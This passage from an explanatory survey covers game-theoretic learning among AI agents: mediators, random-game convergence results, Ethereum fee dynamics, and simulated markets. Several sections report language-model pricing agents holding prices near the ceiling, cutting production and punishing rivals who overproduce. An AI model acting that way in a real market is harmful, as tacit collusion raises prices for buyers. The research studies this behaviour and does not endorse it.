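| **Agent cooperates** | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| **Agent defects** | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Committing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly best if the other agent also commits. The agents get the benefit of conditional cooperation without reading each other's code. However, the dominance is only weak, as in the second-price auction. If the other agent always defects, committing earns the same 0 as defecting, so an agent discovers the advantage only if both agents happen to commit at the same time.

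A mediator that acts for the agents can also achieve more than one that only recommends. For the two shopping agents, the best private recommendations yield an average of 5.25 each. Suppose instead that a mediator goes slowly for both agents if both commit, which gives each 6, and goes fast for an agent that commits alone. An agent that backs out then faces a fast opponent and gets at most 2, so neither gains by backing out. Ivanov and his co-authors report a more general result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in every symmetric game, some mediator makes it an equilibrium for all agents to commit and achieves the highest total payoff. But if one developer refuses to commit and its agent always goes fast, the mediator goes fast too, and the committed agent gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by going slowly.

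In larger games, nobody knows the right policy for the mediator in advance. Ivanov and his co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a mediator alongside agents that each learned only from their own experience, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public good game. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total payoff, agents sometimes refused to commit, either because its choices didn't serve them or because they could exploit those that had committed. They fixed this by adding constraints that made committing worthwhile for each agent. The mediator also became more effective when each commitment lasted for several moves. The researchers did not try to prevent groups of agents from leaving together, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

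### Influencing which agents companies deploy

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (December 2025) argue that mediators should act at an earlier stage, by influencing which agents companies deploy. The players in their game are the companies, and each company's action is the agent it deploys, including its model, prompt and tools. The payoffs summarise how well the deployed agents will do against each other. The paper supports its argument with worked examples, not experiments.

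In one example, two companies' agents bargain over a contract. Each company chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Company 1's dominant strategy is the cheap model, and company 2's is the cheap model with the tool. With these choices, each company gets 3.90. If both chose the expensive model and company 2 did without the tool, company 1 would get 3.91 and company 2 would get 4.23. Uncoupled learners should easily settle on the dominant strategies, which leave both companies worse off.

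A platform that banned the tool would raise the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. Both companies would still choose cheap models, but Company 1 would get 4.62 and Company 2 would get 3.85. Company 2 might object, because it would lose 0.05. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this kind of concern, and also that banning useful tools can hold back innovation.

Their other mediators leave the choices open. In another example, the companies choose whether their agents will negotiate in free-form language or a structured format. If both choose language, company 1 gets 5 and company 2 gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, each gets −2. The mediator promises company 1 a bonus of 6 for choosing language when company 2 doesn't. Language is now company 1's dominant choice, and company 2 does best by choosing it too. Rational companies that foresee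 this never trigger the bonus. Learners would sometimes trigger it at first, but the game is now dominance-solvable, which makes it one of the easy cases for uncoupled learning.

The mediator can also toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both companies, which gives each an average of 4. Or it can influence their choices by deciding what to tell them, for example about users' preferences that only the platform can observe.

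### Agents in a simulated marketplace

All these designs assume that agents respond to incentives reasonably well. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested language-model agents in a simulated market where some shopped for consumers and others represented competing businesses. The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit, but only when search worked ideally, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

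A buyer that takes the first offer undermines a mechanism that relies on comparing offers, since sellers then compete on speed whatever the payment rule. The operator could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, though a model might still pick the first offer on the list. The first-offer result comes from a simulation with 2025 models, and newer models may compare offers more carefully. Still, it suggests that an operator should test the rules on the agents that will use them, because a proof about ideal bidders or low-regret learners may not apply to them.

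### Who writes the rules?

Changing the rules requires someone who owns the venue where the agents interact. An ad exchange can choose its auction format, and a marketplace can adjust its fees. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source agent frameworks and decentralised systems often have no authority that could enforce payments. When a scraping agent visits a website, the only party that can set rules is the site's owner, who is also a player because it deploys the blocker. Two companies' agents that negotiate by email have no venue. Most encounters between agents on the open internet are probably like these last two cases.

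An owner may also have its own interests. The mediator in the 2025 steering method maximises an objective of its choice, minus its payments. Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to promote social welfare, but the same tools can serve other aims. Kolumbus and Nisan observe that in ad auctions the platform often also supplies the bidding agents, which may serve the auctioneer better than the advertiser.

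Favouring one side can even be free. In the example of the two negotiation formats, a platform that sells language-model tokens would earn more if both companies chose free-form language. It could get them to do so by promising company 1 a bonus that it would rarely or never have to pay. Company 2 would then end up with 3 instead of the 5 it would get under the structured format.

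## How often do games defeat independent learners?

Disclosure, joint training and new rules all have drawbacks, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often agents would fail to settle without them. If such failures are rare, most developers can safely ignore the theorems. Two groups of researchers have studied how common they are, and their answers at first seem opposite.

### Games that learners can handle

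Simple independent learning provably works in several well-known classes of games, although in one of them usually only the long-run average settles.

| Class of game | What converges | A setting that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | The long-run average; day-to-day play only under special rules | A fraud filter and a fraudster |
| Potential | Day-to-day play, if agents improve one at a time | Navigation apps choosing roads |
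| Dominance-solvable | Day-to-day play | Second-price auctions |

The oldest result for zero-sum games is about fictitious play, in which each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. In two-player games, those frequencies converge to an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues recall that average play under low-regret rules also approaches equilibrium in these games, while day-to-day strategies may cycle, diverge or become chaotic. Newer methods, such as optimistic mirror descent, make day-to-day play converge too. In the website game, the blocker and the scraper circle because each reacts to the other's current strategy. An optimistic learner also reacts to the latest change in its payoffs, so in effect it responds to where its opponent is heading, and play spirals in to the equilibrium. The game between a fraud filter and a fraudster is nearly but not exactly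 zero-sum, because the filter's owner also loses money by blocking honest customers.

A potential game has a single number, the potential, that falls whenever a player makes a change that benefits itself. Suppose 100 drivers use two identical roads, 60 on one and 40 on the other, and each driver's delay equals the number of cars on their road. The potential is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 60 plus the sum from 1 to 40, or 1,830 + 820 = 2,650. A driver who leaves the busier road cuts their delay from 60 to 41, and the potential also falls by 19. The potential can't fall forever, so drivers who switch one at a time to cut their delays must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. Convergence is no longer guaranteed if everyone reacts at once in large steps, as the overshooting navigation agents did.

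In a dominance-solvable game, learners drop dominated actions one after another. A second-price auction is close to dominance-solvable, but bidding one's true value is only weakly dominant, so the losing agent in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions never settled on a bid.

### Filling the payoff table at random

To find out how typical such games are, researchers fill a payoff table with random numbers and keep it fixed while the players learn. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) looked for best-reply cycles in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*. Two players who take turns choosing their best reply to each other's last action either reach a pure equilibrium or repeat such a cycle forever. Several well-studied classes of games never have these cycles. They include potential games, dominance-solvable games and supermodular games, where a higher action by one player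 makes a higher action more attractive to the other, as often happens when shops set prices. Two-player zero-sum games can have them, and the website game does.

Most random games with many actions have cycles. When each player has 30 actions and the two players' payoffs are unrelated, 36% of games have only cycles, 48% have both cycles and pure equilibria, and 16% have only pure equilibria. Cycles are more common when the players' payoffs are opposed. With ten actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycles.

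Pure equilibria are much rarer in random games when the players' payoffs are opposed. In a zero-sum game, a pure equilibrium has to be the row player's highest payoff in its column and lowest in its row. With ten actions per player, about one random zero-sum game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium, compared with about two in three when the players' payoffs are unrelated.

Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six learning rules, including reinforcement learning, fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, starting each game from 100 different points. The share of actions in cycles rather than equilibria predicted each rule's average failure rate well, with an R² above 0.75. It is less informative about any particular game, because one rule often settled in a game where another did not.

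### Chaos and the number of players

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, had already studied two players with 50 actions each. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action and updates it by

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \pi_i, \qquad x_i \propto e^{\beta Q_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is what action $i$ would earn against the opponent's current mix and $x_i$ is the probability of choosing it. A large $\alpha$ means a short memory, and a large $\beta$ means a strong reaction to the scores. Economists have found that rules of this family describe human learning in experiments reasonably well.

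Play settled in some games and cycled or became chaotic in others. In one chaotic run, an action's probability fell as low as $10^{-72}$ between bursts of heavy use. Galla and Farmer argue that play this complicated cannot be forecast from any reasonable amount of data, and they conjecture that no learning method works for some games.

Play was most stable when games were nearly zero-sum and learners had short memories, and least stable when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, so instability did not simply increase as payoffs became more opposed. Pangallo and colleagues found the opposite trend for a version of the same learning rule, probably because their learners took much larger steps.

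More players make chaos more likely. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that when payoffs are unrelated and each of $p$ players has very many actions, this kind of learning settles on a single point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}.$$

The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten, and it keeps rising as players are added. The formulas also imply that, at the threshold, two players choose an action one standard deviation better than average about 2.7 times as often as an average one, while ten players choose it only 1.4 times as often. In a large random game, these learners are therefore stable only if they hardly act on what they have learned. They also don't settle at a Nash equilibrium, because they keep using actions they know to be worse.

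The evidence for large games is mostly theoretical. A game with ten players and ten actions each requires 100 billion random payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four actions each. The predicted boundary matched the simulations well for two players but less well for five. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports a simple form of chaos with two players and two actions each, so chaos does not require a large game.

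### Most games with a pure equilibrium are learnable

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. They study best reply with inertia, where in each round each player independently switches to its best reply to the others' previous actions with some fixed probability, say ½, and otherwise repeats its last action. The rule is uncoupled and requires only one round of memory.

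Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that no rule of this kind can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But Johnston and colleagues prove that best reply with inertia eventually reaches one and stays there in all but a tiny share of random games that have a pure equilibrium and enough players for the number of actions. That share shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

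In a random game with 20 players and two actions each, about ten players would like to switch at a typical combination of actions, so play can move in about ten directions. Who moves is random, so play takes different routes until it reaches an equilibrium. In the counterexample behind the impossibility result, play is stuck in a loop where only one player at a time wants to switch. In the random game, the probability that only one player wants to switch at a given combination is about one in 52,000, and this kind of loop needs several such combinations in a row.

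A companion paper, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026), covers games with many actions and few players. It examines how often every combination of actions outside equilibrium has a path of best replies to every pure equilibrium. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share without this property tends to about 1.3% for three players and 0.002% for four as the number of actions grows, but to 100% for two players. The paper also cites an earlier result that two players who accept any improvement, not just the best one, can find a path to a pure equilibrium in nearly all such games, so always choosing the best reply can be a handicap.

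### The other 37 per cent

All these results assume that a pure equilibrium exists. A game in which $n$ players have $k$ actions each has $k^n$ combinations of actions. If all payoffs are drawn independently at random, each combination is a pure equilibrium with probability $1/k^n$, because each player's action has a $1/k$ chance of being the best reply to the others' actions. The expected number of pure equilibria is therefore exactly 1. Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini proved in 2000 that in large games the number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of having none approaches $1/e$, or about 37%.

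In the 37% of games without a pure equilibrium, some agent can always do better by switching actions, so best reply with inertia never settles. These games have only mixed equilibria, as do Jordan's ring and the website game. Hart and Mas-Colell's random-search rules can come close to a mixed equilibrium, but only if every agent follows them.

The 37% figure is also an average over games in which the players' payoffs are unrelated. Agents that try to catch, block or outbid each other have opposed payoffs, and the calculation for ten-action games suggests that very few such games have a pure equilibrium. The optimistic theorem may therefore be least useful in the games where developers are most worried about instability.

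### Why the results seem to conflict

*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain the disagreement. The team, which included researchers from both groups, let players choose best replies one at a time and varied only the order. When the next player is chosen at random, play reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one, provided there are more than two players. Play almost never reaches one when the players take turns in a fixed order.

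Play in a fixed order is deterministic, so once it returns to an earlier combination of actions with the same player due to move, it repeats itself forever. If the players can face $q$ different situations, a random path typically returns to an old one after about $\sqrt q$ steps, while finding an equilibrium takes about $q$ steps. The chance of reaching an equilibrium is therefore roughly $1/\sqrt q$. With two players, the order makes no difference because a player who moves twice in a row has nothing to change the second time. If each of the two has $m$ actions, the chance is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$, or 18% for 100 actions.

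The learning rule therefore matters at least as much as the game. Galla and Farmer's learners adjust their probabilities gradually and deterministically, so no random move can take them out of a cycle, whereas Johnston and colleagues' players switch between definite actions and rely on chance to reach an equilibrium. The two groups also studied different games. Johnston and colleagues exclude every game without a pure equilibrium and get their best results with many players, while most of the simulations that produced cycles and chaos had two players with many actions and often opposed payoffs.

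The two studies also consider different lengths of play. Most of Pangallo and colleagues' simulations ran for between 500 and 5,000 rounds, but Johnston and colleagues prove only that play settles eventually, and they expect this to take exponentially long. Thirty players with two actions each have about a billion combinations of actions, only one or two of which are likely to be equilibria. If play wanders more or less at random, it could take hundreds of millions of rounds to find one. Someone who watched only the first 5,000 rounds would call the game unstable, even though play would eventually settle, as the theorem says.

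### Real games are not random

A developer can't use either group's percentages to estimate how likely a real market is to settle. Johnston and colleagues give every possible set of preferences equal weight, and they acknowledge that this makes potential games vanishingly rare even though such games are a natural model of congestion. Their theorem also covers any class that makes up a fixed share of the games with a pure equilibrium, but it does not cover traffic games, because their share shrinks to zero.

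Markets and negotiations, too, have structure that random games lack. In a real market, charging \$10.00 earns almost the same profit as charging \$10.01, whereas in a random game the two profits are unrelated. In a negotiation, two plans that differ only in how they respond to an offer nobody makes must earn the same payoff. Such ties are common in games with several moves, and these theorems exclude them.

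This structure often helps learners find an equilibrium. The companion paper describes simulated auctions in which learning algorithms kept finding equilibria that no theorem had guaranteed. But the structure can also hinder learners, as it does in Jordan's ring.

Pangallo and colleagues use random games as a baseline, as the ecologist Robert May did with food webs. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists concluded that they must be unusual and have since tried to explain why. We don't yet know whether real games are stable.

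### A test on live markets

A platform that hosts many agents could measure how often their mutual adaptation keeps them from settling down. It would choose markets at random, not just those that drew complaints, and record every agent's actions. In each market, it would then temporarily stop all agents but one from learning. If the behavior of the agent still learning settles down, but starts changing again when the others resume learning, mutual adaptation is the likely cause. If its behavior keeps changing while the others are frozen, the cause is probably changing demand or the agent's own randomness. Repeating the test with a different agent each time would guard against coincidences.

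Small random changes to agents' actions would also show which alternatives give the agents higher payoffs. The platform could use the results to check whether the market has a pure equilibrium and how opposed the agents' payoffs are.

A sample of 300 randomly chosen markets could be enough. If none showed instability caused by learning, the platform could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its markets have the problem. A high rate among markets with stable demand would support those who expect instability, and developers could learn from it which kinds of market to avoid.

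## What do deployed language-model agents do?

Instability is easier to look for in simulated markets than in live ones, because researchers can repeat a run and calculate the equilibrium exactly. Several groups have put language-model agents into such markets. Whether the theorems help explain the results depends on what, if anything, a deployed agent learns.

### What counts as learning after release

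A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed after deployment. If the agent also keeps no record of earlier rounds, it gets the same prompt and draws its action from the same probabilities every round, so it plays a fixed mixed strategy. Theorems about learning don't apply to such agents because they don't learn. When two of them play each other, their strategies never change but need not form an equilibrium.

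Agents' behaviour can cycle when their prompts include the rival's latest move. Suppose two sellers' agents each undercut the price they see by a cent, and return to the maximum price when it reaches cost. Prices will fall and jump back forever, even though neither agent is learning. Each agent follows an uncoupled rule with one round of memory, which is too little to guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium even in games that have one, such as the game with the licence.

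An agent that sees a longer history or keeps written notes can adapt even though its weights stay fixed. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) describe such a deployment as an "induced learning rule" in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. The prompt, the form of the history, the notes and the time between decisions all affect how the agent responds to experience. The rule is usually uncoupled, since the agent sees its own profits and at most the rival's actions. But the rule has memory and some randomness, so the 2003 theorem doesn't cover it. Hart and Mas-Colell's limits on finite recall still apply if the agent sees only a window of recent rounds and keeps no notes. None of this settles what a given agent will do in a given market, so the agent has to be tested there.

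Developers may also retrain a model on records of its deployment and release a new version. If each developer rewards only its own agent, this process is uncoupled too. It probably matches the 2003 theorem most closely, because the current weights correspond to the current strategy and each update moves them towards higher reward. However, each release is a large step, and a company that releases two versions a year takes only ten in five years. Over so few steps, whether each release overshoots matters more than where the process would eventually end. The experiments below all keep the language models' weights fixed, so they test only adaptation through histories and notes.

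### A market that most learners can solve

Bichler and colleagues used the standard Bertrand model of price competition. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 a unit. In each round, buyers want 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36 and buy them all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. The sellers choose from 21 prices, 0.013 apart.

If both sellers charge three steps above cost, each earns three steps of margin on half the units. A seller who undercut by one step would earn more, with two steps of margin on all the units. The same is true at every higher price, so the only equilibria in which both sellers charge the same price with certainty are at the three lowest prices, 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

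This game is easy for uncoupled learners. The highest price is never better than the next-highest and is sometimes worse, so a seller can rule it out. The seller can then rule out the next-highest for the same reason, and so on down to 0.113.

To check this, Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm with itself. They ran each pairing ten times, for ten million rounds each time, and measured the average market price over the last 250 rounds. In 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, this average was in the equilibrium range. The exception paired PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, with a form of fictitious play, and its average price was 0.219.

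UCB chooses the price with the best average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Five of its seven pairings also ended in the equilibrium range, but two copies of UCB stayed at about 0.343, close to the ceiling. This is probably because UCB doesn't choose at random, so two copies that begin alike keep posting the same price and never record a profit from undercutting. The reported figures fit this explanation. The gains each copy could make by changing its price while the other kept its price total 217 per round, which equals the combined gains for two sellers tied at 0.343 if each could undercut the other by one step.

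Pricing algorithms can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. Pairs that could work out what every price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds. Pairs that learned only from the prices they had tried took a median of about 640,000 rounds, which is 73 years if prices change once an hour. For most businesses, how these algorithms behave before equilibrium therefore matters more than the equilibrium itself.

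### One model, two interfaces

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that language-model agents can keep prices above the stage-game equilibrium when sellers' products differ somewhat. Bichler and colleagues rebuilt that kind of agent with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and compared it with a cheaper design that calls the same model less often.

The raw-history agent receives a list of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. Every round, it rewrites its notes and posts one price. Its prompt makes long-run profit the top priority. The summary agent decides only every 25 rounds. It receives a table of how each of its own prices performed over the last 75 rounds, but not the rival's prices. It assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and software draws prices from these probabilities until the next decision. Its prompt is neutral. Both agents are instructed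 not to communicate with competitors, whereas the sellers in the double-auction experiments could message each other.

In the market with identical goods, two raw-history agents ended with an average market price of 0.322 over five runs of 300 rounds, while two summary agents ended at 0.113 over ten runs of 2,000 rounds. The profit-oriented prompt can't explain the difference, because summary agents that had that prompt and decided every 50 rounds also ended at 0.113.

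Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately and in combination to find out which ones matter. They used a market with differentiated products, where a seller that charges more loses only some of its customers. The table gives each version's average price over five runs, on a scale where 0 is the stage-game Nash price and 1 is the price that maximises the two sellers' joint profit.

| History | Rival's price | Agent's output | Price index |
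|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Visible | Any price | 0.97 |
| Raw | Visible | One price from a list | 1.09 |
| Raw | Visible | Probabilities over the list | 1.07 |
| Raw | Hidden | Any price | 0.56 |
| Summary | Visible | Any price | 0.53 |
| Summary | Hidden | Any price | 0.31 |
| Summary | Hidden | Probabilities over the list | 0.24 |
| Summary | Hidden | Probabilities, every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

Asking the agent for probabilities instead of a price made little difference, but changing what it saw made a large difference. Five runs are too few for precise estimates, especially when the agent saw the raw history but not the rival's price. Single runs in that condition ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Still, every run with a summarized history and hidden prices ended below every run of the original version.

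The agents with the highest prices also changed them least. Raw-history agents that could name any price repeated their previous price in 92% of their last fifty decisions, and those that chose from the list did so every time. Summary agents that gave probabilities without seeing the rival's price repeated theirs in 32% of those decisions when they decided every round and 2% when they decided every 50 rounds. Prices had therefore almost stopped changing in the markets furthest from the stage-game Nash equilibrium, while the agents closest to it were still trying different prices. Using distance from that equilibrium to measure instability would have ranked these agents in reverse order.

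### Two ways of adapting

The agents' notes may explain why the interface matters so much. In the market with identical goods, raw-history agents mention the rival's reactions, price wars or similar themes in 94% of their notes, compared with 34% for summary agents. The summary agents write mainly about which of their own prices have sold. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how a model actually decides, but they are consistent with the prices. A raw-history agent sometimes turns down a profitable undercut because it expects the rival to lower its price in return. The summary agent behaves more like a single-agent learner that treats its rival as part of the environment.

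For the summary agent, they were able to write down a learning rule that imitates it. Number the prices from 0 at cost to 20 at the ceiling. With the values that fitted best, the rule gives price $k$ a score of roughly

$$S_k = v_k - 0.096\,(k-m)_+,$$

where $v_k$ is a running average of the profit from that price, as a share of monopoly profit, and $m$ is the price the agent has used most in the latest block. The term $(k-m)_+$ counts how many steps $k$ lies above $m$, and is zero for lower prices. The rule favours prices with high scores, tries a few slightly higher ones, and takes a little over half of each new distribution from the agent's own recent prices. A price one step higher earns at most 0.05 more when it sells, so a penalty of 0.096 per step tends to push prices down.

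Bichler and colleagues then replaced the language model with this rule in 70 simulated markets. The rule's final price differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, a smaller error than that of any competing learning rule. They also proved that the rule can have lasting regret against certain fixed sequences of prices, so guarantees for low-regret learners may not cover an agent that behaves like this.

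The summary agent can still be very profitable. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learners, it earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit. It undercut the standard learners while they were still experimenting with high prices. Some companies may therefore adopt these agents to beat slower software, whether or not they face other language models.

### When competitors choose different interfaces

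Competing companies are unlikely to design their agents exactly the same way. Bichler and colleagues therefore mixed raw-history agents with summary agents that decide every round, in the market with identical goods. The table gives the average market price over the last 100 rounds. Each result comes from a single run of 300 rounds, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

| Agents in the market | Price | Pattern |
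|---|---|---|
| One raw-history, one summary; both see rival's price | 0.356 | Stable near the ceiling |
| One raw-history, one summary; summary agent can't see rival's price | 0.26 | Recurring cycle |
| One raw-history, two summary | 0.112–0.118 | Near equilibrium |
| Two raw-history, one summary | 0.112 | Near equilibrium |
| Three raw-history | 0.26 | Repeated falls and resets |
| Four raw-history | 0.36 | Stable at the ceiling |

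The cycle in the table is what Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. The raw-history agent holds a high price, and the summary agent learns from its own sales that it can profit by pricing just below it. The raw-history agent occasionally undercuts its rival to win back customers, then returns to the high price. The summary agent earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 rounds, even though it had less information.

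When both agents could see each other's prices, play was steadier. The raw-history agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The summary agent matched that price in two thirds of those rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest, earning 66% of the profit. The raw-history agent averaged about 87 per round. If it had always charged one step less and its rival hadn't reacted, it would have averaged about 206, so the agents were not in equilibrium in the stage game. They may have been in equilibrium in the repeated game, but that depends on how the summary agent would have reacted to the lower price, which Bichler and colleagues did not test.

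The raw-history agent had the same settings in both runs. A company could therefore leave its agent unchanged and see a steady market start to cycle because a competitor gave its agent different inputs.

The outcome also varied with the model and its reasoning setting. Bichler and colleagues paired the raw-history agent with an agent that posts a single price from a summary, and let each see the other's price. With Gemini 3 Flash, the market price ended at 0.28 and the summary agent earned 86% of the profit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and reasoning switched off, both agents stayed at the price ceiling and split the profit equally. With the same model on medium reasoning, the price was 0.34 and the raw-history agent earned 96% of the profit. These are again single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

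### Agents that produce less than Nash predicts

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that prices are high because language models can't find the equilibrium. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and total production determines the price. In the paper's version, firms also choose how much to invest in reducing their costs.

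Most of the experiments used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 reached the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against an opponent that always played its equilibrium strategy, taking 30 rounds on average. It also converged in all three runs against an opponent that always chose the best reply to the previous round. Two later models reached equilibrium less often against the fixed opponent, GPT-4o in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

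In nine runs of 300 rounds, two copies of GPT-4 often produced much less than at the Nash equilibrium, sometimes only half as much. The average price over the last 50 rounds ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price. Buyers in this market spend the same total amount whatever the price, so the firms jointly gain from every cut in production. Before paying for investment, each firm earns 25 at equilibrium and 37.5 if both halve their production.

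Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents restricted production deliberately. They point out that investment stayed near its best level, and that if both firms had switched to best replies at any point, production would have returned to within 1% of equilibrium in about three rounds on average. This shows that the equilibrium was reachable, but not that the agents meant to avoid it. Full investment was the best choice whatever the rival did, so it was easier to learn than the right level of production. Two agents adjusting to each other could drift towards low production without planning to.

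The result also depends on who else is in the market. With five GPT-4 firms of different sizes, prices were 12–32% above the Nash level in three runs. The smallest firm produced more than its equilibrium amount and benefited from the others' restraint. When Deshpande and Jacobson made the two largest firms play best replies, the price came close to the Nash level.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that the prompt can also decide the outcome. They used Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity and pay what they bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each agent, agent 1's payoff is

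$$\pi_1 = \frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the bids. At the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5 and each gets 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the capacity each, but their payoffs rise to 0.9.

When Yao and colleagues prompted agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. In another prompt, they told agents to maximise their total over ten rounds, explained that both would gain from lower bids, and advised them to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. In three ten-round trials, these agents approached the best joint outcome. Since the prompt practically describes that outcome, the trials mainly show that the model can carry out a cooperative plan, much as Kang's tests did. Yao and colleagues don't state how many runs they made in total.

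Their Cournot game is more informative about how agents sustain cooperation. However, they print the cooperative prompt only for the bidding game, so it is unclear how much similar advice the agents had here. Each of two agents earns $x_i(15 - x_1 - x_2)$ from producing $x_i$. At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and each earns 25, but each would earn about 28.1 if both produced 3.75. In the run that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents started at 5. One cut its production to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both were producing 3.75 by the fifth round.

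The researchers then made one agent overproduce. The other raised its production to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent had cut back, so its restraint was conditional on its opponent's. Overproducing raises an agent's profit by about 3.5 in a single round, but if both agents then return to Nash production, it loses about 3.1 per round. Two rounds of retaliation are therefore enough to make overproduction unprofitable.

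Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation largely to a sense of fairness. They treat each agent as if it added the other's profit to its own with a weight $\theta$, and infer the weight from its production. If agent 1 produces 4 while agent 2 produces 5, for example,

$$\theta_1 = \frac{15 - 2x_1 - x_2}{x_2} = 0.4.$$

At 3.75 each, both weights equal 1, as if each agent cared as much about the other's profit as its own. But in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible, one agent's weight fell to 0 and it played its best reply. That looks more like self-interest in a repeated game than fairness, although the agents mentioned fairness in their written reasoning.

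Some of the agents were unstable. When the prompt didn't state the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, in ways that depended heavily on the model. In groups of more than two, agents that saw only total production acted somewhat erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its payoff. Yao and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened. Instability when no end is stated is worrying because many real deployments have no end date. But a missing end date doesn't always cause trouble. The raw-history agents were told to seek profit "in the long run" with no last round named, and their prices were mostly orderly.

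### How far these results carry

All these games have an equilibrium in definite actions, and simple uncoupled rules can usually find it, so departures from it are not examples of the failure that Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003. A better explanation is that agents with a memory are playing a repeated game, and the folk theorem shows that high prices can be part of an equilibrium in such a game. The experiments don't show how language models would behave in Jordan's ring or in the game between the scraper and the blocker. Both games require agents to find the right probabilities, and the case for expecting instability is strongest in games of this kind.

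The runs are also short. In one 300-round run, Bichler and colleagues paired the raw-history agent with coin betting, an algorithm that can work out what every price would have earned. For about 200 rounds, the agent kept returning to high prices while the algorithm undercut it. The agent then stopped doing so, and both prices fell to about 0.19. An observer who stopped at round 200 would have reported a lasting pattern of high prices. In the market with four raw-history agents, attempts to raise the price kept failing until round 74, when all four agents moved to the ceiling and stayed there. An observer who stopped before then could have wrongly concluded that the agents would not sustain high prices.

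The language models in these markets nearly always faced copies of themselves. Even in the mixed markets, agents with different interfaces ran on the same model. This is closer to self-play than to a meeting between agents from separate developers. In Hayler and colleagues' Cat & Dog game, programs from different developers' models often clashed over the light. But a high price is a simpler signal, so agents from different developers might still follow each other's prices upwards. Testing this would only require running the same markets with a different company's model on each side.

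## Does failing to converge do harm?

Stable play can be good or bad for the people it affects. In the simulated markets, some sellers' prices settled close to cost and others near the ceiling. Unstable play can also have very different effects, leaving users almost unaffected, making the agents better off than they would be at equilibrium, or causing large losses within minutes.

### A fee that keeps moving

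Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, records its users' transactions in blocks. Each transaction uses gas, a measure of computing work, and each block has room for a limited amount. Users used to bid for this space in a kind of first-price auction. Since 2021 they have paid a base fee per unit of gas, which the software adjusts after every block:

$$b_{n+1} = b_n\left(1 + d\,\frac{g_n - T}{T}\right).$$

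Here $b_n$ is the fee for block $n$, $g_n$ is the gas the block used, $T$ is the target and $d$ sets the size of the adjustment. In 2022 the target was 15 million gas, the maximum was 30 million and $d$ was 0.125. A full block therefore raised the fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowered it by 12.5%.

The fee would stay constant at the price where users want exactly 15 million gas per block, but it may never settle there. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) showed that the fee can settle or become chaotic, depending on $d$. Chaos can occur even when demand is constant, and in practice it often appears as alternating full and empty blocks.

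The designers mainly wanted blocks to meet the target on average. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proves that at $d = 0.125$, the long-run average block size is never below the target and at most about 6.3% above it, whatever the pattern of demand.

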